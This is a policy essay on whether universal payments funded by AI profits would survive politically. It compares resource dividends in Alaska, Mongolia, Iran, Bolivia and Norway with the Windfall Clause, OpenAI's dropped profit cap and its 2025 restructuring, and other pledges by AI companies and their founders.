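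### What Alaska's constitution protects

Hammond's plan protected the fund better than it protected the dividend. Nobody can spend the principal without another constitutional amendment, and the whole fund was worth about $85 billion in mid-2025. But this protection doesn't cover investment profits, which all go into a separate account, the earnings reserve, that the legislature can spend by an ordinary vote. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *SB 26 and Percent of Market Value Methodology* explains that the principal keeps up with inflation only if legislators move money back into it. In 2026 they moved $1.49 billion.

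Protecting the principal could also interrupt the payments. The state can draw only on the earnings reserve, so it could run short of spendable money while still owning tens of billions of dollars in investments. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor's FY27 Budget* (2026) gives a 33 per cent chance that the reserve will fail to cover a full draw at some point in the next ten years if the state keeps protecting the principal against inflation.

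The share of Alaskans who receive the dividend has held up better than the dividend's value. In 2024 Alaska paid 624,489 people, about 84 per cent of its population. Some of the rest were newcomers or had not filed the required annual application. The legislature has also required recipients to have lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and excluded people with some criminal convictions. When legislators tried to require two years of residence, a state court struck that down too.

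The courts have protected equal treatment and the constitution has protected the principal, but the amount each person receives has depended on politics. Senator Sanders's bill would leave an AI dividend in much the same position.

### Mongolia's election promises

Alaska's formula at least tied the dividend to money the fund had earned. Mongolian politicians promised money from mines that were not yet producing.

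In 2008, copper prices were near a record high and Mongolia was negotiating over Oyu Tolgoi, a huge copper and gold deposit in the Gobi desert. Before the parliamentary election that June, the Democratic Party promised every citizen 1 million tugrik from mining. The ruling Mongolian People's Revolutionary Party offered 1.5 million, about $1,300 at the time and more than half of annual output per person, and won the election. By December the price of copper had fallen by more than half, and early the next year Mongolia asked the International Monetary Fund for a rescue loan.

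The parties, which had formed a coalition after the election, kept part of the promise. They set up a Human Development Fund in 2009 to distribute mining revenue, and by 2011 it was paying every citizen 21,000 tugrik a month, then about $17. At that rate, paying out 1.5 million tugrik would have taken six years. Even these payments cost more than the mines were bringing in, so Mongolia's government relied partly on advances from mining companies and customers, including a Chinese buyer that paid for coal from the Tavan Tolgoi deposit before it was mined.

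The payments ended in mid-2012, around the time of the next election. They had gone to everyone for more than two years and were worth a meaningful amount to poor herders, but the fund had run out of money.

Citizens also received shares in the state company that owned much of Tavan Tolgoi. The company struggled for years, but people who kept their shares received some dividends in the 2020s, long after the monthly payments had stopped. This supports the view that property lasts longer than payments from a budget, although the shares paid nothing when people needed the money most.

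### A child benefit that kept changing

Mongolia is a rare case of a country that ran both targeted and universal versions of a child benefit within a few years. In 2005 the government began paying 3,000 tugrik a month for each child in poor families with at least three children. In 2006, when officials were having trouble identifying the poor and mining revenue was rising quickly, the government made the benefit universal. It abolished the benefit in 2010 to make way for payments to all citizens.

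When those payments ended in 2012, Mongolia brought back a universal child benefit of 20,000 tugrik a month. Commodity prices fell again, and during another financial crisis in 2016 and 2017 the government restricted the benefit to roughly the poorest 60 per cent of children. International lenders wanted tighter targeting. Coverage later widened again, and in 2020, during the pandemic and in an election year, the government raised the benefit to 100,000 tugrik and covered almost every child.

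Neither the targeted nor the universal version of the benefit lasted long. The first targeted scheme lasted about a year and a half, and the two universal schemes that followed lasted about three and a half years and four years. Coverage mostly followed the government's finances, expanding when mining revenue was high and contracting when it was low. Broad coverage therefore seems to have been more a result of the money available than a cause of the benefit's survival.

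Governments changed who received the child benefit and dropped it for over two years, but they kept bringing it back. They have not brought back the payments to all citizens. This may be because payments for children are easier to defend in a crisis than payments to adults who could work.

### Iran and a sum fixed in rials

Iran made the most generous promise of the four countries that paid cash. For decades it had sold fuel, electricity and bread at home for far less than they were worth. In December 2010 the government raised those prices steeply and compensated people with 455,000 rials each a month, about $45 at the official exchange rate. The payments were less of a windfall than Alaska's because recipients now paid more for fuel, but they still came from the country's energy wealth.

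The government had planned to pay only people on lower incomes. It collected information on households and sorted them into groups, but so many people complained about their classification that it decided to pay everyone who registered. More than 70 million people registered, over nine-tenths of the population. A family of five received about three-quarters of the monthly minimum wage.

The payment stayed at 455,000 rials for more than a decade. Sanctions, a falling currency and government borrowing pushed up prices. Some of the borrowing funded the payments, which cost more than the higher energy prices brought in. By early 2022 the payment had lost more than 90 per cent of its purchasing power, and a family of five received about 5 per cent of the minimum wage.

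Openly reducing the number of recipients was much harder. In 2014 Iran's government, under President Hassan Rouhani, asked people who did not need the payments to give them up. Around 2.4 million did, a small fraction of recipients. Two years later parliament told the government to remove 24 million better-off people, but officials removed far fewer, partly because they lacked reliable income data and feared the public reaction.

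Inflation reduced the real cost of the old payment without requiring officials to identify the rich. The government replaced that payment in May 2022, when it ended a subsidy for imported food. The new payments were 4 million rials a month for the poorest 30% of the population and 3 million for the next 60%. The richest 10% no longer qualified.

By then the old payment was worth less than $2 a month at the market exchange rate, so the richest tenth had very little reason to defend it. Universality helped keep everyone enrolled for 11 years but did not protect the payment's value.

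### Bolivia's pension changes owners

In the mid-1990s President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada sold half the shares in Bolivia's main state companies, including oil and gas, electricity and telecommunications, to private investors. Most of the remaining shares went into a fund for the country's adults. The dividends were to fund the Bonosol, an annual pension of $248 for everyone aged 65 or over. This was a large sum for old people in the countryside, few of whom had any other pension.

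The first payments went out in May 1997, a few weeks before a general election. The shares did not earn enough to cover them, so the fund managers borrowed the difference. Sánchez de Lozada's party lost the election, and the next government suspended the pension. When payments resumed around the end of 2000, they had a new name and were worth about $60 a year.

Sánchez de Lozada returned to office in 2002 and restored the pension to roughly its original value. Protesters forced him out the following year, largely over a plan to export natural gas, but the pension stayed. In 2008 President Evo Morales, a socialist who opposed almost everything else about the privatisation, replaced it with the Renta Dignidad. The new pension lowered the qualifying age to 60 and paid 2,400 bolivianos a year, then about $320, or three-quarters of that to people with another pension.

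Evo Morales paid for much of Bolivia's universal pension, the Renta Dignidad, with a tax on oil and gas, taking money that had gone to regional governments. Leaders in several regions objected bitterly, but they were arguing over who should pay, and few wanted to be seen opposing pensions. Later governments raised the pension several times, even as gas revenue fell after 2014.

Morales had already taken back the oil and gas company shares that the fund held for citizens, without paying for them. Those shares had paid for the old-age pension, but the government expanded the pension after taking them, so property is not always the strongest claim. Bolivians had only an indirect claim on the shares, through a fund few could have described, but they knew when the pension arrived and how much it was.

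The age limit probably helped too, since voters tend to be protective of pensioners. The original Bonosol was less universal than it looked, because Bolivians who were not yet adults at the end of 1995 would never have qualified. Morales removed that restriction.

| Benefit | Existence | Coverage | Value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | Passed since 1982 | Mostly passed | Failed from 2016, now about a third of the formula payment | Some added, on residence and criminal record |
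| Mongolia's payments to citizens | Failed in 2012 | Passed while they lasted | Failed, far below the election promise | Passed while they lasted |
| Mongolia's child benefit | Interrupted, 2010–12 | Changed repeatedly | Frozen from 2012, raised fivefold in 2020 | Means test added and dropped |
| Iran's cash payment | Passed until its replacement in 2022 | Mostly passed, then the richest tenth excluded | Failed | Mostly passed |
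| Bolivia's old-age pension | Interrupted, then restored | Widened in 2008 | Failed in the late 1990s, later recovered | Mostly passed |

### Norway pays no dividend

Norway also made a promise about its oil money, but to future generations collectively. It established its oil fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. The fund now holds well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 for each citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). The money goes into the national budget to help pay for public services, and nobody receives a cheque.

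Since 2001 Norwegian governments have followed a rule that, over time, they should spend only the expected real return on the country's oil fund. They set that return at 4 per cent of the fund's value a year, and lowered it to 3 per cent in 2017. The rule is a political agreement that a majority in parliament could abandon. It also allows governments to spend more in a recession and less in a boom.

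Norway's fund can provide more than $11,000 per citizen a year at a 3 per cent withdrawal rate. Alaska's draw is worth about $5,400 per resident, and the $1,000 dividend uses roughly a sixth of it. Norwegians may therefore get more from their fund than Alaskans do, but they get it through hospitals, universities and lower taxes.

Norway's fund has survived for over three decades without dividend recipients, which is a problem for Hammond's argument that a fund needs them to protect it. The fund's money goes into the government budget, so ministries and the people who use their services have an interest in keeping the flow steady. Because there is no separate dividend, politicians can't win votes by promising a larger one.

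Norway also had advantages that an AI fund might lack. Its government was effective and widely trusted before the oil came, and it kept its ordinary taxes, whereas Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and became more dependent on oil. Norway's fund grew so quickly that governments could increase spending and still follow the rule, so it is weak evidence about how such an agreement would cope with a long decline. Norway's example also shows only that the fund lasted, because a particular group of Norwegians could lose a service the fund helps pay for and no one would count it as a broken promise about oil.

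### How AI money differs from oil money

A company that dislikes Alaska's oil taxes can stop drilling, but it can't take the oilfield with it, and the state owns most of the land its oil comes from. An AI company, by contrast, can move its profits to a subsidiary abroad and run its models in another country's data centres. Public ownership of shares would help with this, as Trammell and Ho argue, but shares in today's leading AI companies would be worth much less if a foreign rival overtook them.

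Oil royalties also depend on how much a company sells, so the state gets paid even if the company makes no profit. Shareholders usually have to wait until the company has money to distribute. Zuckerman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit because they spend so much on computers and energy. The tax on tokens that Alex Bores proposes would be more like an oil royalty than a fund of shares is.

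Even profitable technology companies prefer to reinvest their money rather than pay dividends. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, an essay critical of AI wealth funds, Cameron (2026) calculates that the 5 per cent annual payout in Sanders's plan is about ten times what technology shares typically pay in dividends. If a $7 trillion fund received half a per cent a year, it would have $35 billion to distribute, or about $103 for each American, instead of more than $1,000. The fund could sell shares to raise the rest, but Cameron points out that it would then lose some of the votes meant to give the public influence over the companies.

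Norway invested its oil income in small stakes in thousands of companies around the world, so a fall in the oil price now does limited damage to its fund. An AI fund that kept its original shares would remain tied to the industry that created it, and could spread its risk only by selling some of those shares.

AI revenue is also harder to predict than oil revenue. Oil has a daily market price and engineers can estimate how much is left, yet forecasters still get oil revenue wrong. In 2025 Alaska expected a budget surplus of about $130 million. Within months, a cut of $2.52 in the forecast oil price, along with lower production and higher deductible costs, turned this into a deficit of $51 million, before any extra spending. Nobody can predict with similar confidence what AI companies will earn in ten years, or whether competition will lower prices so much that most of the gains go to their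 customers.

That uncertainty makes it easier for politicians to make promises like those made in Mongolia in 2008. Sanders's estimate of more than $1,000 a person is based on share prices in mid-2026, before any payment has been made. Averaging the fund's value over several years would make payments steadier. If the value halved after four steady years, Alaska's five-year average would fall by 10 per cent once the bad year was included, while Sanders's one-year average would fall by half.

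Alaska's government took money from the dividend when oil revenue fell, but an AI dividend could come under pressure when AI profits are high. If AI replaces many workers, governments could lose income tax and face higher welfare bills at the same time as those profits rise. A finance minister would then want the fund's money most when the fund was largest, and could argue, as Alaskan legislators do, that schools and hospitals need it more than the average household does.

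## Do AI developers keep their promises when the profits arrive?

Alaska's legislators have to cut the Permanent Fund dividend in public, and they have usually been more generous in election years. An AI company's directors can drop a promise to share benefits at a private board meeting. They answer to shareholders, who gain when the promise is dropped, while the people who lose have no vote and may never have heard of it.

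Much of the evidence from the welfare state applies poorly to AI companies' promises. Older Americans defended Social Security because they lived on it, but nobody can live on profits that a company has yet to earn. A company may worry about how its staff, customers and regulators would react to a broken promise, but few of them depend on the money either, so a private promise has to rely more on its legal terms.

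### A pledge tied to world output

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is an early proposal for AI firms to commit to donating part of any extremely large profits. Firms would sign before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such sums. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profits within its bracket. The brackets would be based on the firm's profits as a share of world output.

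Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and a firm's profits equal 2 per cent of it, or $2.4 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | The firm's profits in this bracket | What it owes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | 0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| 10–100% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The firm owes about $251 billion, a little over a tenth of its profits. The largest companies can already reach the 1 per cent bracket. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned about $161 billion in 2022, when world output was roughly $100 trillion, so it would have owed around $600 million.

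Linking the brackets to world output stops inflation and ordinary growth from pushing firms into higher ones. But it also means a firm would owe less on the same profits if AI made the whole world richer. If output doubled to $240 trillion and the firm still earned $2.4 trillion, it would owe only $21.6 billion.

Signing the pledge would cost a firm little at first. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting for the delay and the low probability, they put the expected cost at about $650 million in 2010 dollars, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They argue that the low expected cost also makes the pledge lawful, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what directors could expect when they agreed to it.

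A firm that pledges to share windfall profits from AI, and then earns them, would owe hundreds of times more than the expected cost its directors approved. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that such a firm would look for loopholes, use accounting to shift its profits, or simply refuse to pay. They thought careful drafting could deal with some of this. They left open who should receive the money, mentioning both retraining for people who lose their jobs and benefits for humanity in general.

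### Would firms stay in?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied whether firms would want to sign the pledge and whether they would later withdraw. They added the pledge to an existing model of a race to build transformative AI. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Safety slows a firm down, so the winner is the firm with the highest capability minus safety.

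The model has a measure called enmity, *e*, for how much a firm minds losing to a rival. It is 0 if losing is as good as winning and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. A similar measure, *d*, describes how much a firm minds the prize going to good causes. If the winner has pledged a share *p* of the prize and reached safety level *s*, the payoffs are

winner: (1 − *pd*) × *s*

loser: [(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) + *p*(1 − *d*)] × *s*.

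If two firms have *e* at 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's, a leader without a pledge can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without giving the rival a reason to overtake it. The leader's payoff is then 0.4 and the rival's is 0.2. If both firms have pledged 80 per cent of the prize and *d* is 0.25, the rival has less to gain from winning, so the leader can choose full safety. The leader's payoff rises to 0.8 and the rival's to 0.7.

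Bova and colleagues found that firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, for instance because it has more competitors. They also found that firms rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead. In the example, the leader would like to cut the pledge to two-thirds, which is still enough for full safety and would raise its payoff to 0.83, but it prefers the original pledge to none. A leader so far ahead that it would be safe without the pledge gains nothing from it and may want to leave.

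These results depend on three convenient assumptions: that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that no firm can get rich without risking disaster, and that every firm trusts the winner to pay. The model tests whether firms leave during the race, but the temptation to break the promise is greatest afterwards. Once the leader in the example has built its system safely, it keeps 0.8 if it pays and 1 if it refuses. So Bova and colleagues show that firms have a good reason to sign, but someone else still has to make the winner pay.

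Firms are also more willing to sign if they like where the money will go. A clause written to attract signatures might therefore favour the founders' preferred causes over people with a stronger claim.

### What a court could order

If the winning developer refused to pay, the other party to the contract, perhaps a charity created to receive the money, would have to sue. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, rates the lack of useful remedies as the most serious problem with the Windfall Clause in English law and sees no easy fix.

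If a developer breaks its promise to a charity, an English court can award damages or order the developer to do what it promised. If the developer has sold a nearly finished AI system to a company that never signed the clause, the charity has to prove what it lost to win damages, and a judge who regards trillion-dollar profits as speculative may award very little. The court is also unlikely to reverse the sale if the buyer acted in good faith, and it won't order a developer to keep a promise for which the developer received nothing in return.

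A firm might therefore break the contract on purpose. If the firm in the earlier example thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of being made to pay the $251 billion it owes, refusing to pay would cost it about $100 billion on average, plus legal fees.

Better drafting would help. The charity could give something in return for the pledge, and the contract could forbid particular kinds of sale. The firm could also promise shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something money can't replace.

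Competition law also poses a smaller risk. If many developers signed and publicly urged their rivals to join, a regulator might treat the clause as collusion and declare it void. The analysis calls this unlikely but still advises signatories not to promote the clause loudly. The drawback is that companies don't answer to voters, so they mainly risk their reputation by breaking a promise, and they risk less of it if the promise was quiet.

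### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a comparable promise in 2019 and has already been tempted to drop it. The company began as a nonprofit in 2015, but in March 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise billions for computing power and announced a limit on what investors and employees could earn from it (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose mission was to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI also warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

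OpenAI's profit cap was looser than it sounded. The company negotiated a separate limit with each later investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects the public information, including a 2021 remark by Sam Altman that the limit was down to "single digits", apparently for new investors. It also cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not confirmed. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times in ten years and 3,800 times in twenty.

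For years the cap cost investors nothing because OpenAI was worth too little for any of them to reach it. By early 2025 its valuation was $300 billion. A comment on *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* points out that if the company had been worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its first investors would have reached their limit at that valuation. This calculation leaves out later share issues, which would have reduced their stakes. Even so, OpenAI's announcement in May 2025 that it would remove the cap came when time-inconsistency predicts it would.

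Altman explained why OpenAI was dropping its profit cap in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but that there were now many strong competitors. He also wrote that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions, and that ordinary shares were simpler. According to Fortune (2025), Altman also said that demand for AI had exceeded expectations and that easier access to capital would help with mergers.

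This argument has some merit. If rivals offer unlimited returns, investors may go to them, and a right to all of a failed company's excess profits is worth nothing. But a company could use the same argument to get out of almost any expensive promise that its competitors haven't made.

Investors could also push for the restructuring more directly. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could reduce its commitment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Lovely's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025) describes a letter in which OpenAI's lawyers said many potential investors had stayed away because of its unusual governance. However, Bloomberg had earlier reported that investors wanted more of the October 2024 funding round than was available.

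### What the nonprofit received instead

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

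Whether this was a good exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The total that investors and employees could have claimed under their caps is not public, so suppose it was $1 trillion.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's claim under the caps | A 26% stake |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
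| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

On these figures, the foundation does better if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if it earns a windfall of the size the cap was meant to share. The warrant would narrow the gap, but OpenAI says only that the extra shares would be "significant". If the caps really were going to rise by 20 per cent a year, the nonprofit gave up less than the table suggests.

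*OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* puts the value taken from the nonprofit in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But the foundation now owns shares and doesn't have to wait for investors to reach their profit caps. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, announced that the foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI's risks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he did not say over what period it would spend the money.

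The cap no longer exists. The broader promise to share the gains still stands, but its value falls short in the cases where the gains would be largest.

### Who can sue on humanity's behalf?

OpenAI's promise to all of humanity covers eight billion people, but hardly any of them could sue to enforce it. Members of the public generally can't sue a charity for neglecting its purpose, because charity law gives that job mainly to state attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as the representative of OpenAI's beneficiaries, "all of humanity".

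OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The company dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and objections from former employees and dozens of Californian nonprofits. In return for not opposing the final version, Jennings required that the nonprofit have the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and that those directors consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security.

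The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California Attorney General Bonta's terms for OpenAI. A San Francisco court settles any dispute, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control. These terms are legally binding and a public official can enforce them, but they don't preserve the profit cap or include the $25 billion commitment.

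The critics who fought the restructuring had similar priorities. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen was harsher, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Lovely reports that when Not For Private Gain analysed the May plan, it set the profit caps aside to concentrate on the company's legal duty to its mission. The campaigners thought that duty mattered most, and they may have been right, but their choice left the profit caps, which would have produced the money, with fewer defenders than the promise of nonprofit control.

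Attorneys general also choose which cases to bring. A legal expert quoted in Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* said that statute clearly gives them the right to sue, but that it was unusual that one might do so.

Elon Musk, who now owns a competing AI business, tried to enforce the promise as a donor. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and argued that the gifts created a charitable trust. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, indicated that Musk could challenge the restructuring only if they had created one (Fortune, 2025). The next month, California's attorney general refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, according to a court filing by OpenAI (*Statement of Recent Decision*, 2025). Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless sent the trust claim to trial, ruling that Musk could sue even though he had donated through an intermediary (Bloomberg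 Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had donated the money without conditions. According to Michigan Public (2026), a win for Musk could have sent up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge agreed. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

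Musk had three years to sue, and the two sides disagreed about when that period began. Musk said the breach was complete only when Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the caps, while OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit company in 2019 (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). A promise that a company loosens step by step is hard to enforce in court, because by the time someone can show much harm, the deadline to sue may have passed.

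Charity law may protect a universal cash payment even less. In *Shenandoah Valley National Bank v. Taylor* (1951), Virginia's highest court considered a will that left money to pay every child in the first three grades of one school an equal sum each Christmas and Easter. The court ruled that the trust was not charitable, because the payments did not depend on need and the children could spend them as they liked. The trust failed, and the money went to a relative. A company trust that paid equal dividends to rich and poor could face the same objection, though a fund for poor people would not.

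### The Anthropic founders' 80 per cent

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. This is a personal promise that no attorney general enforces, and the founders could drop it without breaking a contract. The Giving Pledge, through which many billionaires have promised to give away at least half their fortunes, similarly describes itself as a moral commitment.

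The advantage of the 80 per cent pledge over a fixed sum is that the promised amount rises with the founders' wealth. But the pledge does not name recipients, so it is neither universal nor targeted, and no group yet has a reason to defend it.

A founder who holds 1 per cent of an AI company worth $1 trillion has a $10 billion stake, so a pledge to give away 80 per cent of it comes to $8 billion. A stock-market listing makes the stake easier to sell, but it doesn't oblige the founder to give anything away by a particular date. Insiders also usually agree not to sell for some months after a company lists, so it is almost impossible to tell from the first weeks of trading whether founders will keep their word.

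A stock market listing makes some founders' gifts easier for outsiders to check. Directors and senior officers of listed American companies must report gifts of their shares to the regulator within two business days. The rule applies to founders only if they hold such posts, and a gift to a founder's own foundation would count as a donation long before the money reached anyone else.

### Promises with a named holder

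A small group may also be unable to enforce a promise meant to benefit it. In 1969, three companies took federal money to train and employ jobless people from East Los Angeles. Residents later sued, saying the companies had not provided the jobs. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), the California Supreme Court ruled that the residents had no right to sue, because the companies had made the contract with the government and the residents merely stood to benefit from it. Workers displaced by AI could be in the same position if a developer promised a government that it would retrain them.

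General Motors workers are better placed to enforce their profit-sharing deal because their union signed the contract. It entitles eligible workers to roughly $1,000 each for every $1 billion the company earns before tax in North America. In 2019 the union got a $12,000 cap on the payment removed, and for 2024 workers received up to $14,500. The union can take General Motors to arbitration if it doesn't pay, and can threaten to strike when the contract comes up for renewal.

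A company could give everyone similar protection by signing a contract with a public fund whose trustees had a duty to sue. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund might lead to a suitable fund, but the company has not promised to pay into it. The trustees would also have to be independent of the company. The OpenAI Foundation has the shares and the legal standing to defend its claim, but the 2025 agreements required only two of its eight directors to stay off the company's board.

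## What happens when the recipients have little political power?

General Motors workers can threaten to strike over their profit-sharing money because the company can't build trucks without them. The pensioners who defended Social Security could vote. People who receive an AI windfall might have neither kind of power. AI could make most workers unnecessary, and many of the poorest people live in countries with no say over AI companies or the governments that tax those companies.

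### What workers had to bargain with

Welfare states may have grown partly because owners needed healthy, literate workers, and those workers could strike. Governments also needed wages to tax and conscripts for their armies. Trammell and Ho add that city life made it easier for workers to organise.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled part of this history in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, an elite facing a revolt can offer to share its wealth, but it has little reason to keep paying once the threat passes. Suppose the elite could pay the poor at most 10 a year, and a successful revolt would be worth 4 a year to them. If the poor can organise a serious threat every second year, they can expect an average of 5 a year, which is more than a revolt would bring, so occasional payments are enough to prevent one. If they can threaten revolt only one year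 in five, they can expect an average of only 2, and they will not trust the elite's promises. The elite then has to give them the vote, which lets them demand payment even in years when they cannot threaten revolt.

If the poor can never threaten anyone, the elite doesn't have to offer them payments or votes. Full automation could bring this about, because strikes would no longer stop production and automated police could put down a revolt. People would still have the vote, but they would have lost the power that earlier generations used to win it. In *You Will Eat The Bugs*, Woodhouse expects the state to value people less as their labour loses value. Acemoglu told Fortune in February 2026 that American democracy would not survive if AI destroyed jobs and increased inequality.

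Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that powerful people seldom hand down a lasting social contract. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while mass movements were demanding more radical measures, and Britain built its post-war welfare state after mobilising its whole population for war.

Workers' power mattered even in Germany, the obvious counter-example. Otto von Bismarck introduced lasting social insurance from above in the 1880s, but he did so because he feared the socialists. Saunders also notes in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* that Bismarck was not one of the industrialists who had to pay, whereas the heads of AI companies are helping to design a dividend that their own companies would fund.

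### People who already have little to bargain with

Rich democracies spend an average of about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, although pensioners' labour has little market value. But pensioners can vote and have contributed in the past, so disabled people who have never worked are a harder test.

In the United States, Supplemental Security Income pays disabled and older people with very little money, whether or not they have ever worked. Congress created it in 1972, and its payments rise with prices. But the maximum federal payment is only about three-quarters of the poverty line. A single recipient can have no more than $2,000 in savings and other countable assets, a limit that took effect in 1989 and that Congress had not raised by 2025. Inflation cut the limit's real value by about three-fifths over that time. The programme still exists and its payments have kept their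 value, but its conditions have become much harsher without anyone voting for the change.

Even this precedent depends on taxpayers who could become disabled themselves or have a disabled child, whereas the owners of robots might expect never to need help. Trammell and Ho suggest that rich taxpayers would hold one another to the arrangement. In a voluntary version of this idea, owners would cooperate only with other owners who give money to the public, but Trammell and Ho concede that the owners could renegotiate those terms. Owners who came to control the government could renegotiate the taxes too.

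### Governments that live on rents

Oil states offer some evidence of how governments behave when they don't depend on their people's work. Political scientists call a government a rentier state if it gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its citizens. The theory is that people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say, while the government can spend its income on favours for supporters and on the police. Saunders fears that a national AI fund could similarly turn politics into a fight over who gets a share, though the money would have to come from a working economy rather than a natural resource.

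Researchers disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil were less democratic, even after adjusting for income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries differ from others in many ways. They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data in 2014 and found that oil harmed democracy after about 1980, when many governments had taken control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, public ownership of AI wealth could carry a political risk that taxing private companies does not.

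Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can help democracy in very unequal countries. A government with oil money has less need to tax the rich, who then have less reason to support a coup. An AI fund that took shares from the rich would not reassure them in this way.

The oil monarchies also show that governments sometimes pay people who cannot vote them out. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in new spending. Kuwait, which had an elected parliament but an unelected ruler, gave every citizen about $3,500 and more than a year of free food. It excluded foreigners, who made up roughly two-thirds of the population. Kuwait said the gift marked two national anniversaries, but both governments had good reason to fear unrest, and a government with automated police might fear it less.

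### Does breadth help people without jobs?

If elections still work, mass unemployment could give an AI benefit unusually strong support. If 70 per cent of adults had no job, a benefit for jobless people would cover a majority of voters, and most recipients would depend on it. The choice between universal and targeted benefits would then matter much less than it would earlier, when perhaps 15 per cent had lost their jobs and most other voters were still paying taxes on their wages.

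Hall expects the serious political reaction in the United States to begin when unemployment has risen by two percentage points and the public blames AI, but calls this threshold arbitrary. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. Those estimates come from ordinary downturns, when the economy shrinks as people lose work. AI could put people out of work during a boom, and voters might be angrier at being left out of it.

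People also judge the economy by what happens to neighbours and relatives, so a benefit for displaced workers could have many more defenders than recipients. This potential support somewhat strengthens the case for targeting. It also gives Hall a reason to doubt the offers AI companies are making now, before the people affected have organised. Hall compares such an offer to a settlement proposal in a negotiation that has not begun. Hall would prefer companies to publish better data on job losses and accept commitments that take effect automatically if unemployment rises far enough.

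Making a benefit universal does much less to help it last if recipients' votes stop mattering. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that leaders spend money on the people whose support keeps them in power. By that reasoning, leaders who no longer needed the public's support would have less reason to keep paying out the $350 billion a year that Senator Sanders hopes his fund could pay.

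| Supporters the leader needs | Payment if only they receive it | Payment if all 340 million people receive it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 170 million | $2,059 | $1,029 |
| 1 million | $350,000 | $1,029 |

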